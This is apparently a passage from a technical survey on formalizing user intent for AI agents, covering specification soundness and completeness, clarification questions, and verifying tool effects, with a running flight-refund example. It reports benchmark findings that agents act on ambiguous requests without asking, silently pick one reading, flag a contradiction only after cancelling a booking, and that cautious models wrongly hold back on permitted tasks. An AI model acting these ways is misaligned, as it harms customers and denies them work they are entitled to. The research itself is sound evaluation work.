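*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) scores a specification with two measures. Let φ(i, o) be true if the specification accepts output o for input i. T is a set of inputs paired with known-good outputs, and T′ is the same inputs paired with deliberately altered outputs.

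sound: φ(i, o) is true for every pair in T

completeness = (pairs in T′ that φ rejects) / (all pairs in T′)

Neither soundness nor completeness is enough alone, because an unsound specification rejects some correct outputs and an incomplete one accepts some incorrect ones. For example, a condition that is always true is sound, but its completeness is 0 because it rejects no incorrect outputs. A condition that is always false has a completeness of 1 but also rejects every correct output.

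Researchers don't agree on what the terms mean. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) uses them in Lahiri's sense, but *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) swaps their meanings.

For an agent, the outputs are end states. This example tests the first section's specification, "R1 is cancelled, and the refund list holds exactly one entry, £420 for R1", on five good end states and ten altered ones. In each state, R1 is cancelled and R2 is active unless the table shows otherwise.

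| End states | Number | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Good: one £420 refund to the customer's card, alone, with a confirmation email, with a note of the reason, or with both | 4 | 4 |
| Good: refunds of £400 and £20 to the customer's card | 1 | 0 |
| Altered: R1 still active, £420 refunded | 1 | 0 |
| Altered: no refund, or a refund of £42, £402 or £840 | 4 | 0 |
| Altered: two refunds of £420 | 1 | 0 |
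| Altered: £420 refund recorded for R2 | 1 | 0 |
| Altered: £420 as travel credit | 1 | 1 |
| Altered: £420 sent to another customer's card | 1 | 1 |
| Altered: R2 cancelled as well | 1 | 1 |

The specification accepts only four of the five good states, so it is unsound. It rejects seven of the ten altered states, so its completeness is 0.7. With the repairs from earlier sections, it would read "R1 is cancelled, R2 is active, and the refunds for R1 add up to £420, all paid to the customer's card". This version accepts all five good states and rejects all ten altered ones.

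A perfect score doesn't mean that A equals I. The improved specification would accept a run in which the agent also changed the customer's home address, but the score doesn't reflect this because none of the ten altered states includes that mistake. The score also depends on which alterations are tested. Adding ten more wrong refund amounts would raise the original specification's completeness from 0.7 to 17/20, or 0.85, without making the specification any better.

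### The "common elements" specification

Lahiri applied these measures to an existing collection of specifications for Dafny, the program verifier that Soteria also uses. One task asks for the elements that two arrays, a and b, have in common. GPT-4 had written two conditions:

for every x: x ∈ result → (x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b)

no two entries in the result are equal

The experts who compiled the collection had reviewed this specification and labelled it "strong". However, the first condition keeps wrong elements out of the result but doesn't require the right ones to be in it. An empty list satisfies both conditions because it has no elements that could break them.

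The correction replaces the one-way implication with a two-way one (↔, "if and only if"):

for every x: x ∈ result ↔ (x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b)

Here are both versions for a = [3, 4, 5, 6] and b = [5, 7, 4, 10], whose common elements are 4 and 5:

| Result | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] or [5, 4] | accept | accept |
| [4] | accept | reject |
| empty list | accept | reject |
| [6] | reject | reject |

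Lahiri's program found the gap by changing the expected result. The original specification accepted [4] and [5] and had a completeness of 0.6. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports that a newly generated specification for the same task doesn't have this gap.

The program could handle 64 of the collection's 153 specifications. Its scores mostly matched the experts' labels, but it found gaps in at least two more specifications that the experts had labeled "strong". One was meant to describe the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it required only that no difference exceed the result. An answer of one million would therefore pass for most lists.

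At least three other "strong" specifications failed the soundness test because the test examples were wrong. In one case, someone had entered the cube of 5 as 25. A failed soundness test can therefore mean that an example is wrong rather than the specification.

### Choosing the altered outputs

Lahiri's program alters outputs by simple rules. It swaps true and false, changes a number by up to 10, changes or adds a character in a text, and adds or removes an element in a list. These rules might change the flight refund to £427, but they wouldn't turn it into travel credit.

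Endres and colleagues had already argued that small, fixed edits don't resemble real bugs, so they had language models write many programs for each task and kept the wrong ones. *SpecRL* (2026) has a model propose plausible wrong outputs directly, such as results that are off by one. For one benchmark, Dai and colleagues combined 1,618 wrong programs that people had submitted to programming sites with 969 that a model had written.

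The closest equivalent for agents would be the end states of failed runs. These contain mistakes that agents really make, but someone has to identify the failures first, and new models may fail in new ways.

### How TiCoder asks the user

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, in which the user judges examples instead of formulas. Lahiri's request to remove duplicates from a list is ambiguous.

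1. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests. Suppose three of five programs keep one copy of a repeated number and two remove it altogether.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program. All five return [1, 2, 3] for the input [1, 2, 3], so that input can't separate them. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], three programs return [1, 2, 3, 4] and two return [1, 3, 4].
3. It ranks each test by how evenly it splits the programs, dividing the smaller group by the larger. The first input scores 0 and the second scores 2/3.
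4. It asks the user whether [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should give [1, 2, 3, 4]. The user can accept, reject or call the example undefined.
5. If the user rejects it, TiCoder discards the three programs that return this result. It can then ask about another test.

The same method could be used to choose between specifications. Of the three translations of the flight request in the previous section, B and C accept the state in which the agent cancels R2 and refunds £310, while A rejects it. If the customer said this result was wrong, that one answer would rule out both faulty translations.

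A few examples leave many cases open. Someone who wants [1, 3, 4] in the example above hasn't said whether [4, 2, 4, 1] should give [2, 1] or the sorted list [1, 2]. TiCoder also can't find a misreading that all the candidates share, because no test would then separate them.

A postcondition covers every input, but it too can accept wrong results. For users who want every copy of a repeated number removed, Endres and colleagues give the condition that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input. An empty list always satisfies this condition. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri adds a second condition, that every number occurring exactly once in the input is in the result. For the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the empty list now fails, but [1, 1, 3, 4] still passes even though it contains 1 twice.

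### What the rise from 40% to 84% measures

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers. Most were from academia, according to the original paper, though Lahiri's later article calls them professional developers. Each participant did three short Python tasks, using a different assistant for each. Every task came with five suggested programs, one of them correct, and the participant had to say which one, if any, was right.

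The first assistant showed all five programs. The second asked the participant whether two tests should pass, then removed the programs that were inconsistent with the answers. The third asked the participant to supply the tests' outputs. Participants got 40% of tasks right with the first assistant, 84% with the second and 64% with the third. Only the difference between the first and second assistants was statistically significant.

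A task counted as right only if the participant correctly judged any tests they were shown and chose the correct program. The rise from 40% to 84% therefore measures how often people picked the right program from a short list, not how often a model writes correct code or how often a specification matches a user's intention. Participants worked from the researchers' descriptions, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted. Part of the gain may also come from having fewer programs to choose from. Correct answers about the tests cut the list from five programs to three or four, which would raise the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to between 25% and 33%.

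Accepting or rejecting an example was easier than supplying the answer. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. When participants had to supply the output for [1, 2, 4, 6], half answered 3 instead of 0. Everyone who saw the answer 0 approved it, but Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not have caught a wrong answer of 3. After such a mistake, TiCoder discards every correct program, so they recommend letting users skip a question.

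They also simulated a user who always answers correctly. On one Python benchmark, asking this user one question raised the share of tasks that GPT-4-32k solved with its top suggestion from 67% to 82%. They treat such results as an upper bound for real users.

### Astrogator's readable query

Councilman and colleagues' system, Astrogator, is designed to have the user approve a whole specification instead of separate examples. It checks programs in Ansible, a language in which one computer, the controller, configures others remotely. The specification is a "formal query" in a small, fixed vocabulary that reads roughly like English. For the request "Move the file at /scratch/file.txt to /home/user/data.txt", the query is:

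move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"

The word "remote" is needed because a request to copy a file from one path to another could mean copying it within the remote computer, from the controller to the remote computer, or from the remote computer to the controller. Councilman and colleagues meant the first, but all six models they tried wrote code only for the second. TiCoder would have found no disagreement to ask the user about. A query that names both computers lets the user see the choice.

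The query also omits details that few users could judge, such as a package's exact name on each operating system. It can contain "install numpy", for example, and a hand-built knowledge base supplies the exact name.

Astrogator then computes what changes a program would make and checks whether they include everything in the query. The program may also do other things or rely on facts that aren't in the query, and Astrogator can list these for the user to approve. For the flight, a query might be "cancel booking R1; refund £420 to original card", and the list might include an email to the customer.

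The six models wrote 1,260 programs for 21 tasks. Astrogator accepted 277 of the 334 correct programs (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92%). Of the 70 incorrect programs it accepted, 49 were supposed to copy a file within the remote computer. Councilman and colleagues explain that a program that instead copies from the controller can pass because it would work if the controller held an identical file. Astrogator reported this assumption, but the experiment had no user to object to it. Seven other programs did something unrequested, such as overwriting a file they should have created only if it was missing. A frame condition protecting the existing file would have caught the overwriting.

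These figures measure how well Astrogator checks programs against a correct query. Councilman and colleagues wrote the queries by hand and didn't test whether a model could write them or whether users would notice a wrong one.

### Whether people notice a wrong condition

People often approve conditions that are wrong. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 programmers short Python functions, each with a description and a postcondition. Participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and more experienced programmers did no better.

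The largest difference was on a version of the common-elements task, where 92% recognised the correct postcondition and 10% spotted the incorrect one. The incorrect one fails when the first list repeats a shared number. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the condition requires [1, 1]. The "correct" postcondition has the one-way gap that Lahiri found, so it also accepts an empty list. It counted as correct because the study's definition covered only soundness.

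Plain-English explanations didn't improve accuracy overall. Explanations that left out part of the condition led to more mistakes than exact explanations did, and they made participants more confident than having no explanation. This is a reason for caution about Astrogator, since a readable query can also look right when it is wrong. However, the study's explanations accompanied code, while Astrogator's query replaces the code.

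*STL* (2023) found a similar bias among 62 people who judged whether rules written in a temporal logic would keep an agent safe in a simple game. They judged valid rules more accurately than invalid ones, and those who already knew formal methods were particularly overconfident.

Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten programmers to think aloud. The programmers mostly used counterexamples to confirm a suspicion they already had. A tool could help people who have no suspicion yet by showing them a wrong result that the specification would accept, such as the empty list.

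### Comparing independent translations

A system can also look for mistakes without asking the user, by translating the request several times and comparing the results. The simplest method is to keep the most common translation, but models often repeat the same error. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, 8 of 30 translations shared a mistake and only 5 were correct, so this method would choose a wrong translation.

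Dai and colleagues try to make shared mistakes less likely. For each task, their system builds two small formal languages that express the same condition with different structures. A model translates the request into both languages, and the system accepts a specification only if a solver proves that two translations, one in each language, are equivalent.

Between 50% and 81% of the specifications this method accepted passed the researchers' tests for both soundness and completeness, compared with 28% to 70% for voting, depending on the model and benchmark. The method was also much more selective, accepting a specification for 30% of tasks on the easier benchmark, compared with 73% for voting. Using two languages reduced shared errors only slightly. On the same benchmark, two wrong translations were equivalent 21.9% of the time when they were in different languages and 25.2% of the time when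 they were in the same language.

Disagreement between translations into the two languages can reveal a question to ask the user. One task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside another word, but the task description doesn't specify the answer when the word to look for is empty. For that case, eight of ten translations into one language required the answer "false", while all ten into the other required "true".

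## Ambiguous and incomplete requests

When two translations of a request disagree, one of them may be wrong, or the request may allow both. Suppose R1 leaves on Thursday morning, and the airline's records also hold R3, a refundable £380 flight on Thursday evening. The customer still writes "Cancel my Thursday flight and get me the refund". This request fits R1 and R3 equally well, so it has two reasonable readings.

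### Five kinds of gap

Ambiguity is only one of the ways in which a request can fall short of a specification.

| Kind of gap | Example | What a checker can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "My Thursday flight", with R1 and R3 booked | Test the result against each reading | Work out which reading the customer meant |
| Missing information | "Book me a flight to Rome", with no date | Detect that a required value has no source | Supply the value |
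| Vagueness | "Tidy up my bookings" | Test clear cases, such as cancelling an upcoming flight | Settle borderline cases, such as deleting last month's trips |
| Unstated expectations | The customer doesn't add "and leave my Saturday flight alone" | Test the expectations that someone has written down as defaults | Test the ones nobody thought of |
| Unformed preferences | The customer has never considered whether £450 in travel credit is better than £420 in cash | Test the choice once the customer has made it | Judge either result before then |

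Missing information is the easiest to detect, because a tool's description lists the values it needs. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides each parameter's possible values into valid, invalid and underspecified, then writes test requests for each group. In one example, a user asks an agent to give a guest smart-lock access "tomorrow". The tool needs a start and an end time, and the agent fills in the whole day. Both values are valid, so a check of the tool call alone would pass. A checker would also have to detect that the times came from neither the user nor any record.

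A vague request, such as "tidy up", differs from an ambiguous one because nobody can list all its possible readings. The agent can propose specific changes, such as deleting four past trips, and ask the customer to approve them. A program can then check the agent's actions against the approved list.

If a customer hasn't formed a preference, asking can't reveal one, though it may lead them to form one. The wording of the question could then affect what they choose. A customer who hears that the credit is worth £30 more may choose differently from one who hears that it can't be spent elsewhere.

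### A verdict over several readings

If someone can list the readings, a checker can use all of them. Let φ₁, …, φₙ be specifications, one for each reading. The verdict on the end state s_T is:

- *pass* if every φᵢ(s_T) is true
- *fail* if no φᵢ(s_T) is true
- *undecided* otherwise

For the flight request, the two specifications are:

φ₁: R1 is cancelled, R2 and R3 are active, and the only new refunds are for R1, add up to £420 and go to the card.

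φ₂: R3 is cancelled, R1 and R2 are active, and the only new refunds are for R3, add up to £380 and go to the card.

| End state | φ₁ | φ₂ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 cancelled and refunded | true | false | undecided |
| R3 cancelled and refunded | false | true | undecided |
| R2 cancelled and refunded | false | false | fail |
| R1 and R3 both cancelled and refunded | false | false | fail |
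| Nothing changed | false | false | fail |

The check can't decide whether cancelling R1 was what the customer wanted. The database doesn't record which flight they meant, so no formula about the database can settle it. Both formulas are already precise. Their author could add the currency, the time of the refund or a machine-checked proof that R1 is cancelled, but this would only make each reading more specific.

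More evidence can help resolve the ambiguity. If R3 were non-refundable, "get me the refund" would fit only R1. The verdict here changes only when someone learns more about what the customer meant, unlike the temporary verdicts on "eventually" rules described earlier, which can change as the agent takes further steps.

No end state can satisfy both conditions, because φ₁ requires R3 to be active and φ₂ requires it to be cancelled. A solver can find this contradiction before the agent acts, which shows that the agent must either ask or guess. Other ambiguities are harmless. For example, if "the refund" could mean one payment of £420 or any payments that add up to £420, a single payment of £420 satisfies both readings, so the agent doesn't need to ask.

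The check needs frame conditions, which require that the other bookings stay active and that there are no other refunds. Without them, an agent could cancel and refund both Thursday flights and still pass, because doing so satisfies both readings. The customer would lose a flight they wanted to keep.

The last row of the table shows another problem. An agent that stops to ask which flight the customer means leaves the database unchanged, so the check fails it even though asking was correct. A checker therefore needs a separate result for a run that is waiting for an answer.

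The verdict also depends on which readings are listed. If the list contains only φ₁, the verdict can never be "undecided", and cancelling R1 passes even if the customer meant R3. TiCoder has the same limitation when all its candidate programs are based on the same misreading of the request.

### Whether to act or ask

Asking takes the customer's time, so it isn't always the better choice. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the customer means R1. Cancelling the wrong flight costs £200, and a question costs £5 in time and annoyance. (These numbers are invented.) With p for the probability that R1 is right, L for the loss and c for the cost of asking:

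expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × L = 0.2 × £200 = £40

expected cost of asking = c = £5

Asking is cheaper as long as (1 − p) × L > c, which is the same as

p < 1 − c/L = 1 − 5/200 = 0.975

The agent should therefore ask whenever its confidence is below 97.5%. The threshold is much lower when a mistake is cheap to undo. If the agent picks the wrong seat and changing it costs £6, asking is worthwhile only when its confidence is below about 17%.

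The calculation holds only if the customer's answer is always right. If the customer misreads the question one time in ten and names the wrong flight, asking costs £5 + 0.1 × £200 = £25. That is still less than £40, but the threshold falls to 87.5%.

A question is also worthless if its answer wouldn't change what the agent does. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline with different arrival times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but doesn't help with the choice, whereas asking about an arrival deadline might. They define the value of a question as

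g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

Here h is the conversation so far and z is what the agent asks about. Q is the expected score if the agent asks and then continues, and V is the expected score if it carries on as it otherwise would. The system estimates g by running both options from the same point, and trains a small model to predict g. With a four-billion-parameter language model, the system had the highest average score in all ten test settings. But this training needs an environment that already contains the user's goal and can replay the same conversation many times.

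An airline has no such access to its customers' goals, so it is unclear where the 80% would come from. The airline could count how often past customers with two flights on the same day meant the earlier one, but that rate would describe other people. The agent's model could state its confidence, or translate the request 100 times and count how often it picks R1. This count measures how consistently the model interprets the request, and as the previous section showed, translations often share a mistake.

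Errors in the estimate matter because the threshold is so high. An agent that is 98% confident but right only 80% of the time will act expecting to lose £4 on average, when it will actually lose £40. The costs are also doubtful, because the airline would probably choose the value of L even though the customer may lose the money.

### How often agents ask

Agents usually don't ask for clarification, even when a request leaves out something they need. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes seven versions of each of 48 tasks involving files, reports, scheduling and system administration. One version is complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the context (such as which source to use) or the restrictions on the agent are ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times with each of four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tool calls),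 for a total of 20,160 runs.

A run counted as a success if the agent completed the intended task and followed all the intended restrictions, including any the request left out.

| Version of the request | Success | Runs in which the agent asked | Recoverable failures in which it asked | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | – | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 13.2% | 12.7% | 31.6% |
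| Goal missing | 12.5% | 31.8% | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 11.7% | 13.2% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 15.6% | 16.5% | 29.1% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 33.7% | 5.8% | 7.0% | 36.8% |
| Restrictions missing | 0.0% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 3.2% |

The last two columns are estimates because nobody answered the agents' questions. For each run in which the agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues substituted the average success of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. "Recoverable failures" are those that complete information would have prevented, judged by the same averages. The estimates assume that the user's answer would supply everything missing, and they ignore any rule the agent broke before asking.

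Agents asked most often when the goal was missing, but their questions still covered only 37% of the recoverable failures. When the goal was ambiguous, they covered about 13%, probably because an ambiguous request gives the agent something to act on. Agents showed the same tendency on SABench's ambiguous tasks, where they acted before asking in 38.8% of runs.

An agent may stop without asking for the information it lacks. With one combination of model and harness, 112 of 141 runs with a missing goal ended with the task unfinished and no rule broken, and the agent had asked for information in only 55 of them. How often agents asked also varied greatly by harness. Across the six incomplete versions, they asked in 26.6% of runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

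Some of the failures are debatable. In one task, the complete request is for the number of lines in a file, while the ambiguous version is for "a suitable summary" of it. An agent that reported the number of words would fail, although the ambiguous request can reasonably be read that way. The verdict over readings would have been "undecided".

The 0% for missing restrictions is also harsh. In the published example, the complete request forbids the agent from opening certain protected records. The incomplete version omits this rule, removes the warnings from the tools' descriptions, and says the agent may use any such material that seems useful. It is hard to see how the agent could have known about the rule.

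### Ambiguity that agents don't mention

An agent can also resolve an ambiguity without telling anyone. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and refuse or ask on the other, which differs by a single change to the request, the tools or the data. A model gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always asks or always acts scores zero.

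The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of pairs correctly. The 17 models averaged about 51% on pairs where the request lacked a necessary value and about 39% on pairs where the requested action was ambiguous.

Liu and colleagues also describe runs of several tasks in which the request used a verb with more than one practical meaning. "Finalize" could mean saving a document or sending it, "reconcile" could mean writing a report or placing orders, and "clear" could mean archiving, deleting or publishing. No model pointed out the ambiguity in any of them. Claude Opus 4.7 saved the document instead of sending it, which was the safer choice, but nothing showed that it had considered the alternative. The researchers call this "safety-by-luck". A check of the final state can't distinguish this from a careful decision.

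The researchers picked these cases to illustrate different kinds of failure, so they show what can happen but not how often. In one example of the opposite error, the request was complete, but Opus 4.7 asked for a customer's account number that it didn't need.

Agents can also ask for clarification too late. In a task with contradictory rebooking instructions, seven models mentioned the contradiction only after cancelling the customer's flight, when it was too late to keep the original booking.

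Telling a model to be more careful makes it less likely to act when it shouldn't, but can make it more likely to hold back when it should act. The researchers added an instruction to check that each request was clear and achievable, and never to guess missing details. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 40.1% to 62.9% of pairs, although it wrongly held back on 11.5% of the tasks where it should have acted, up from 5.4%. Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and with the instruction it wrongly held back on 40.7% of those tasks, up from 18.8%, while its score fell from 59.1% to 51.2%. In the calculation above, the instruction mostly raises the confidence a model needs before it acts, so whether it helps depends on how cautious the model already was.

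### Fewer, better questions

When an agent asks for clarification, which questions it asks matters more than how many. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a small model that only writes questions, and tested it on 250 software bug reports that GPT-5 had rewritten to leave out some information. CLARITI asked its questions before a separate coding agent started work, and GPT-5 answered them as a simulated user who had the full report. The software's own tests then determined whether the repair worked.

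| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI fixed only three more bugs than GPT-5, so the two are best treated as equally good at fixing bugs, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. It recovered about three quarters of the success lost because of missing information.

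CLARITI's training rewarded questions that were specific to the bug, that the bug report hadn't already answered, that asked for the kinds of information most closely linked to successful repairs, and that the user could answer. A user can share an error message, for example, but probably doesn't know the internal state of a cache. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. Even with all the rewards, the full report contained the answer to only about 37% of CLARITI's questions.

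A simulated user with the full report is more patient and better informed than most customers, so these results may not carry over fully to an airline. Even there, an agent should probably ask questions that are easy to answer and that determine what it should do, such as "Do you mean the morning flight or the evening one?" "What is the fare class?" is a poor question because it is hard for the customer to answer, the answer doesn't determine what the agent should do, and the agent could look it up.

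Counting an agent's questions isn't enough to measure how well it clarifies a request. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measures how many turns of conversation a coding agent needs to recover each missing requirement. GPT-5-Coder needed 1.5 on average and Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4. But this average covers only the requirements the agent recovered, so an agent that asked one good question and missed everything else would score well. The benchmark therefore also reports the share of missing requirements recovered, which was 95% for GPT-5-Coder.

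### The incomplete-contract argument

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue more generally, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, that no amount of care will make a specification complete. They compare the objective that people give an AI system to a contract between an employer and a worker. An ideal contract, which *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) calls a "complete contingent contract", would state what to do in every possible circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete because the people who write them can't foresee everything, and because covering even the foreseeable cases would make a contract long and strange.

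Human contracts work despite their gaps because shared norms, customs and courts supply the terms that nobody wrote down. An airline clerk who noticed that cancelling R1 would also cancel the customer's flight home would call the customer first, even if no rule required it. A program that enforces only the written terms lacks this support. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who call contracts "usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete", conclude that researchers should try to build AI that can connect such contracts to the norms around them, as people do.

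One reply is that most requests are routine. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which describes a system that requires an agent to prove that each action respects an agreed contract, points out that payments, bookings and access to documents recur constantly. People can therefore write a template once, review it carefully and use it many times. For cancellations, the airline's template might contain three rules:

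- If more than one active booking fits the customer's description, ask which one they mean.
- Refund the full price to the original card unless the customer chooses otherwise.
- Leave every other booking unchanged.

These rules deal with R3, the travel credit and the Saturday flight. Because every cancellation uses the same template, the airline can cover many more cases than one customer could. This largely answers the objection about cost.

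It doesn't answer the objection about foresight. Suppose a strike is about to ground the Thursday morning flight, and everyone who still holds a ticket will get £250 on top of the refund. Even a customer who has made clear that they mean R1 would probably want to wait. If the agent cancels R1 at once and refunds £420, the run still satisfies the template. The airline can add a rule after the first complaint, but that rule won't cover the next unforeseen event.

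The claim that machines can't draw on shared norms also looks weaker than it did in 2018. According to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law article, language models are very good at working out what people meant by the contracts they wrote. The low rate of unauthorised changes on SABench's unambiguous tasks suggests that models can draw on such norms, since the requests rarely stated every limit.

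The article raises more doubts about contracts that machines write, because there may be no human intention behind the words. This applies to a specification that a model drafts from a one-line request. If the draft includes a term about travel credit that the customer never considered, reading it more closely won't reveal what the customer wanted. Models also don't reliably include the terms a contract needs. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents that negotiated contracts with each other left out contingencies they could easily have expressed, and got less value than a simple rule-based negotiator did.

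Defaults and domain rules can cover much routine work, but unusual cases still depend on someone noticing that the written terms don't fit. Clarifying questions help only if the agent notices that something is missing. In AM-Bench, agents asked in 4.9% of the runs where the request left out a restriction.

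## Finding out whether the effect occurred

Even a perfect specification is useless if the checker can't find out what happened. Suppose the agent calls the airline's refund tool and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The trace looks the same whether the refund is on its way to the customer's card or the airline never received the request.

A tool's reply can be wrong about whether its action took effect, and an agent that relies on a wrong reply does worse. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents just after they had written to an AppWorld database. They set the reply to success or failure, independently kept or removed the write, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 finish the task. The table shows how often the whole task succeeded.

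| | Reply reports success | Reply reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Write is in the database | 49% | 38% |
| Write is missing | 28% | 45% |

A false report of success did the most damage. A false report of failure also led to repeated work. In tasks where the write added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. The wording of the failure message may explain part of the difference, because it also included a statement that no data had changed.

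### Four ways the reply and the effect can differ

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, call a tool "atomic" if its reply always matches the change it made. They list four ways in which real tools fall short of this:

| Failure | What the agent sees | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | No reply | The airline received the refund request and may have paid £420 |
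| Delayed visibility | An empty refund list | The refund exists, but the copy of the list that the agent reads is out of date |
| Partial success | "Success" | The airline cancelled R1 but did not create the refund |
| Conflict with another writer | An error | A clerk changed R1 after the agent last read it |

In the first three cases, the agent or checker needs better evidence about the agent's own call. Conflicts also require a decision about which changes by other people matter. A common safeguard gives each record a version number that rises with every edit, and blocks a write if the number has changed since the agent read the record. This check blocks the cancellation even if a clerk has only added a harmless note to R1. A condition check instead tests at the moment of writing whether R1 is still active and refundable. The note doesn't affect it, but it blocks the cancellation if the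 clerk has made R1 non-refundable.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared the version check with the condition check on a real database with 16 kinds of operation. When the other writer's change was harmless, the version check still blocked 80% of the agent's writes, while the condition check blocked none. Neither allowed an unsafe write that the stated conditions covered. However, the condition check missed all five hazards that its conditions didn't cover, which is the usual weakness of a predicate.

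### Who made the change

Suppose the customer phones the airline while the agent is working. A clerk cancels R1 and refunds £420, and the agent's own call then fails. The final state satisfies the specification, although the agent contributed nothing. Zheng and colleagues' checker counts such a run as safely completed. The customer would agree, but a benchmark that counted it this way would measure the clerk's work, and a training reward would reinforce a failed call.

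The checker can also make the opposite mistake and fail the agent for a change the clerk made. If the customer has the clerk cancel R2 as well, the frame condition fails even though the agent didn't cancel R2.

A benchmark can avoid both mistakes by giving each run its own copy of the state, as Agent-Diff does, but *CoAgent* (2026) points out that nobody can copy a live production database this way. Another option is a log that records who made each write. Zheng and colleagues' database keeps such a log, which also stores the old and new versions of each row. The log is useful only if the agent has its own account, because a write made through the customer's login would be recorded as the customer's.

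Even a complete log may not show who is responsible. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes two coding agents working on the same program. One deletes a definition because nothing refers to it, while the other, having seen the definition, adds a reference to it. Each edit is reasonable given what its agent had read, but together they break the program. Agents may not notice such interference. In a case from *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), one agent replaced a shared test file and another carried on with the wrong file.

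### Verify before retrying

An agent that gets no reply to its refund request has to decide whether to send it again. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues handle this in a wrapper, a layer of software between the agent and the tool. The wrapper relies on a read-only check of the tool's postcondition, which has three possible answers:

- *True*: the refund is there.
- *False*: the refund is not there.
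- *Unknown*: the evidence doesn't settle it, for example because the refund list may be out of date.

The third answer, "unknown", matters because a checker limited to "true" and "false" would treat an out-of-date list as proof that the refund was missing. In some cases "unknown" is the only justified answer. *FinalityBench* (2026) contains 45 pairs of payment cases in which all the records look the same. Even an authoritative query returns "unknown" for both payments in a pair, although one will settle and the other will fail.

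The wrapper works as follows:

1. Send the request with an idempotency key, a label that identifies this particular operation. A service that supports such keys carries out each one at most once.
2. If the reply is a clear success or a definite failure, report it and stop.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, wait and then run the check.
4. If the answer is "true", report success without sending anything. If it is "false", send the request again with the same key. If it is "unknown", go back to step 3, up to a fixed limit.

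The key is a hash of the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the current time period. Including the period lets the agent deliberately repeat a request in a later period. But a retry must reuse the original key, because a key computed in a later period would be different and the service would treat the retry as a new request.

Step 2 of the published procedure accepts a clear "success" without reading the state, so it would miss a cancellation tool that returned "success" after doing only half the work.

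### What the wrapper achieved

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper on two simulated tasks with a small model, Gemini Flash-Lite. In one, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. At the highest of three fault levels, the chances were 35% for a timeout, 25% for delayed visibility, 15% for partial success and 10% for a conflict. They ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times, for a total of 300 runs.

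| Task | Faults | Success without wrapper | Success with wrapper | Duplicates without wrapper | Duplicates with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
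| Record invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

Activating a customer had a 100% success rate at the highest fault level, but a fifth of those runs also had duplicate effects. The success condition given in the paper requires only that the customer is active and has an activation time. It doesn't count the welcome messages, although the task asks for exactly one. The same kind of omission let duplicates through in AppWorld.

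The comparison is also biased towards the wrapper, because the other agent had instructions to retry failed calls without checking the state and not to use keys. The results don't show how the model would have behaved without those instructions.

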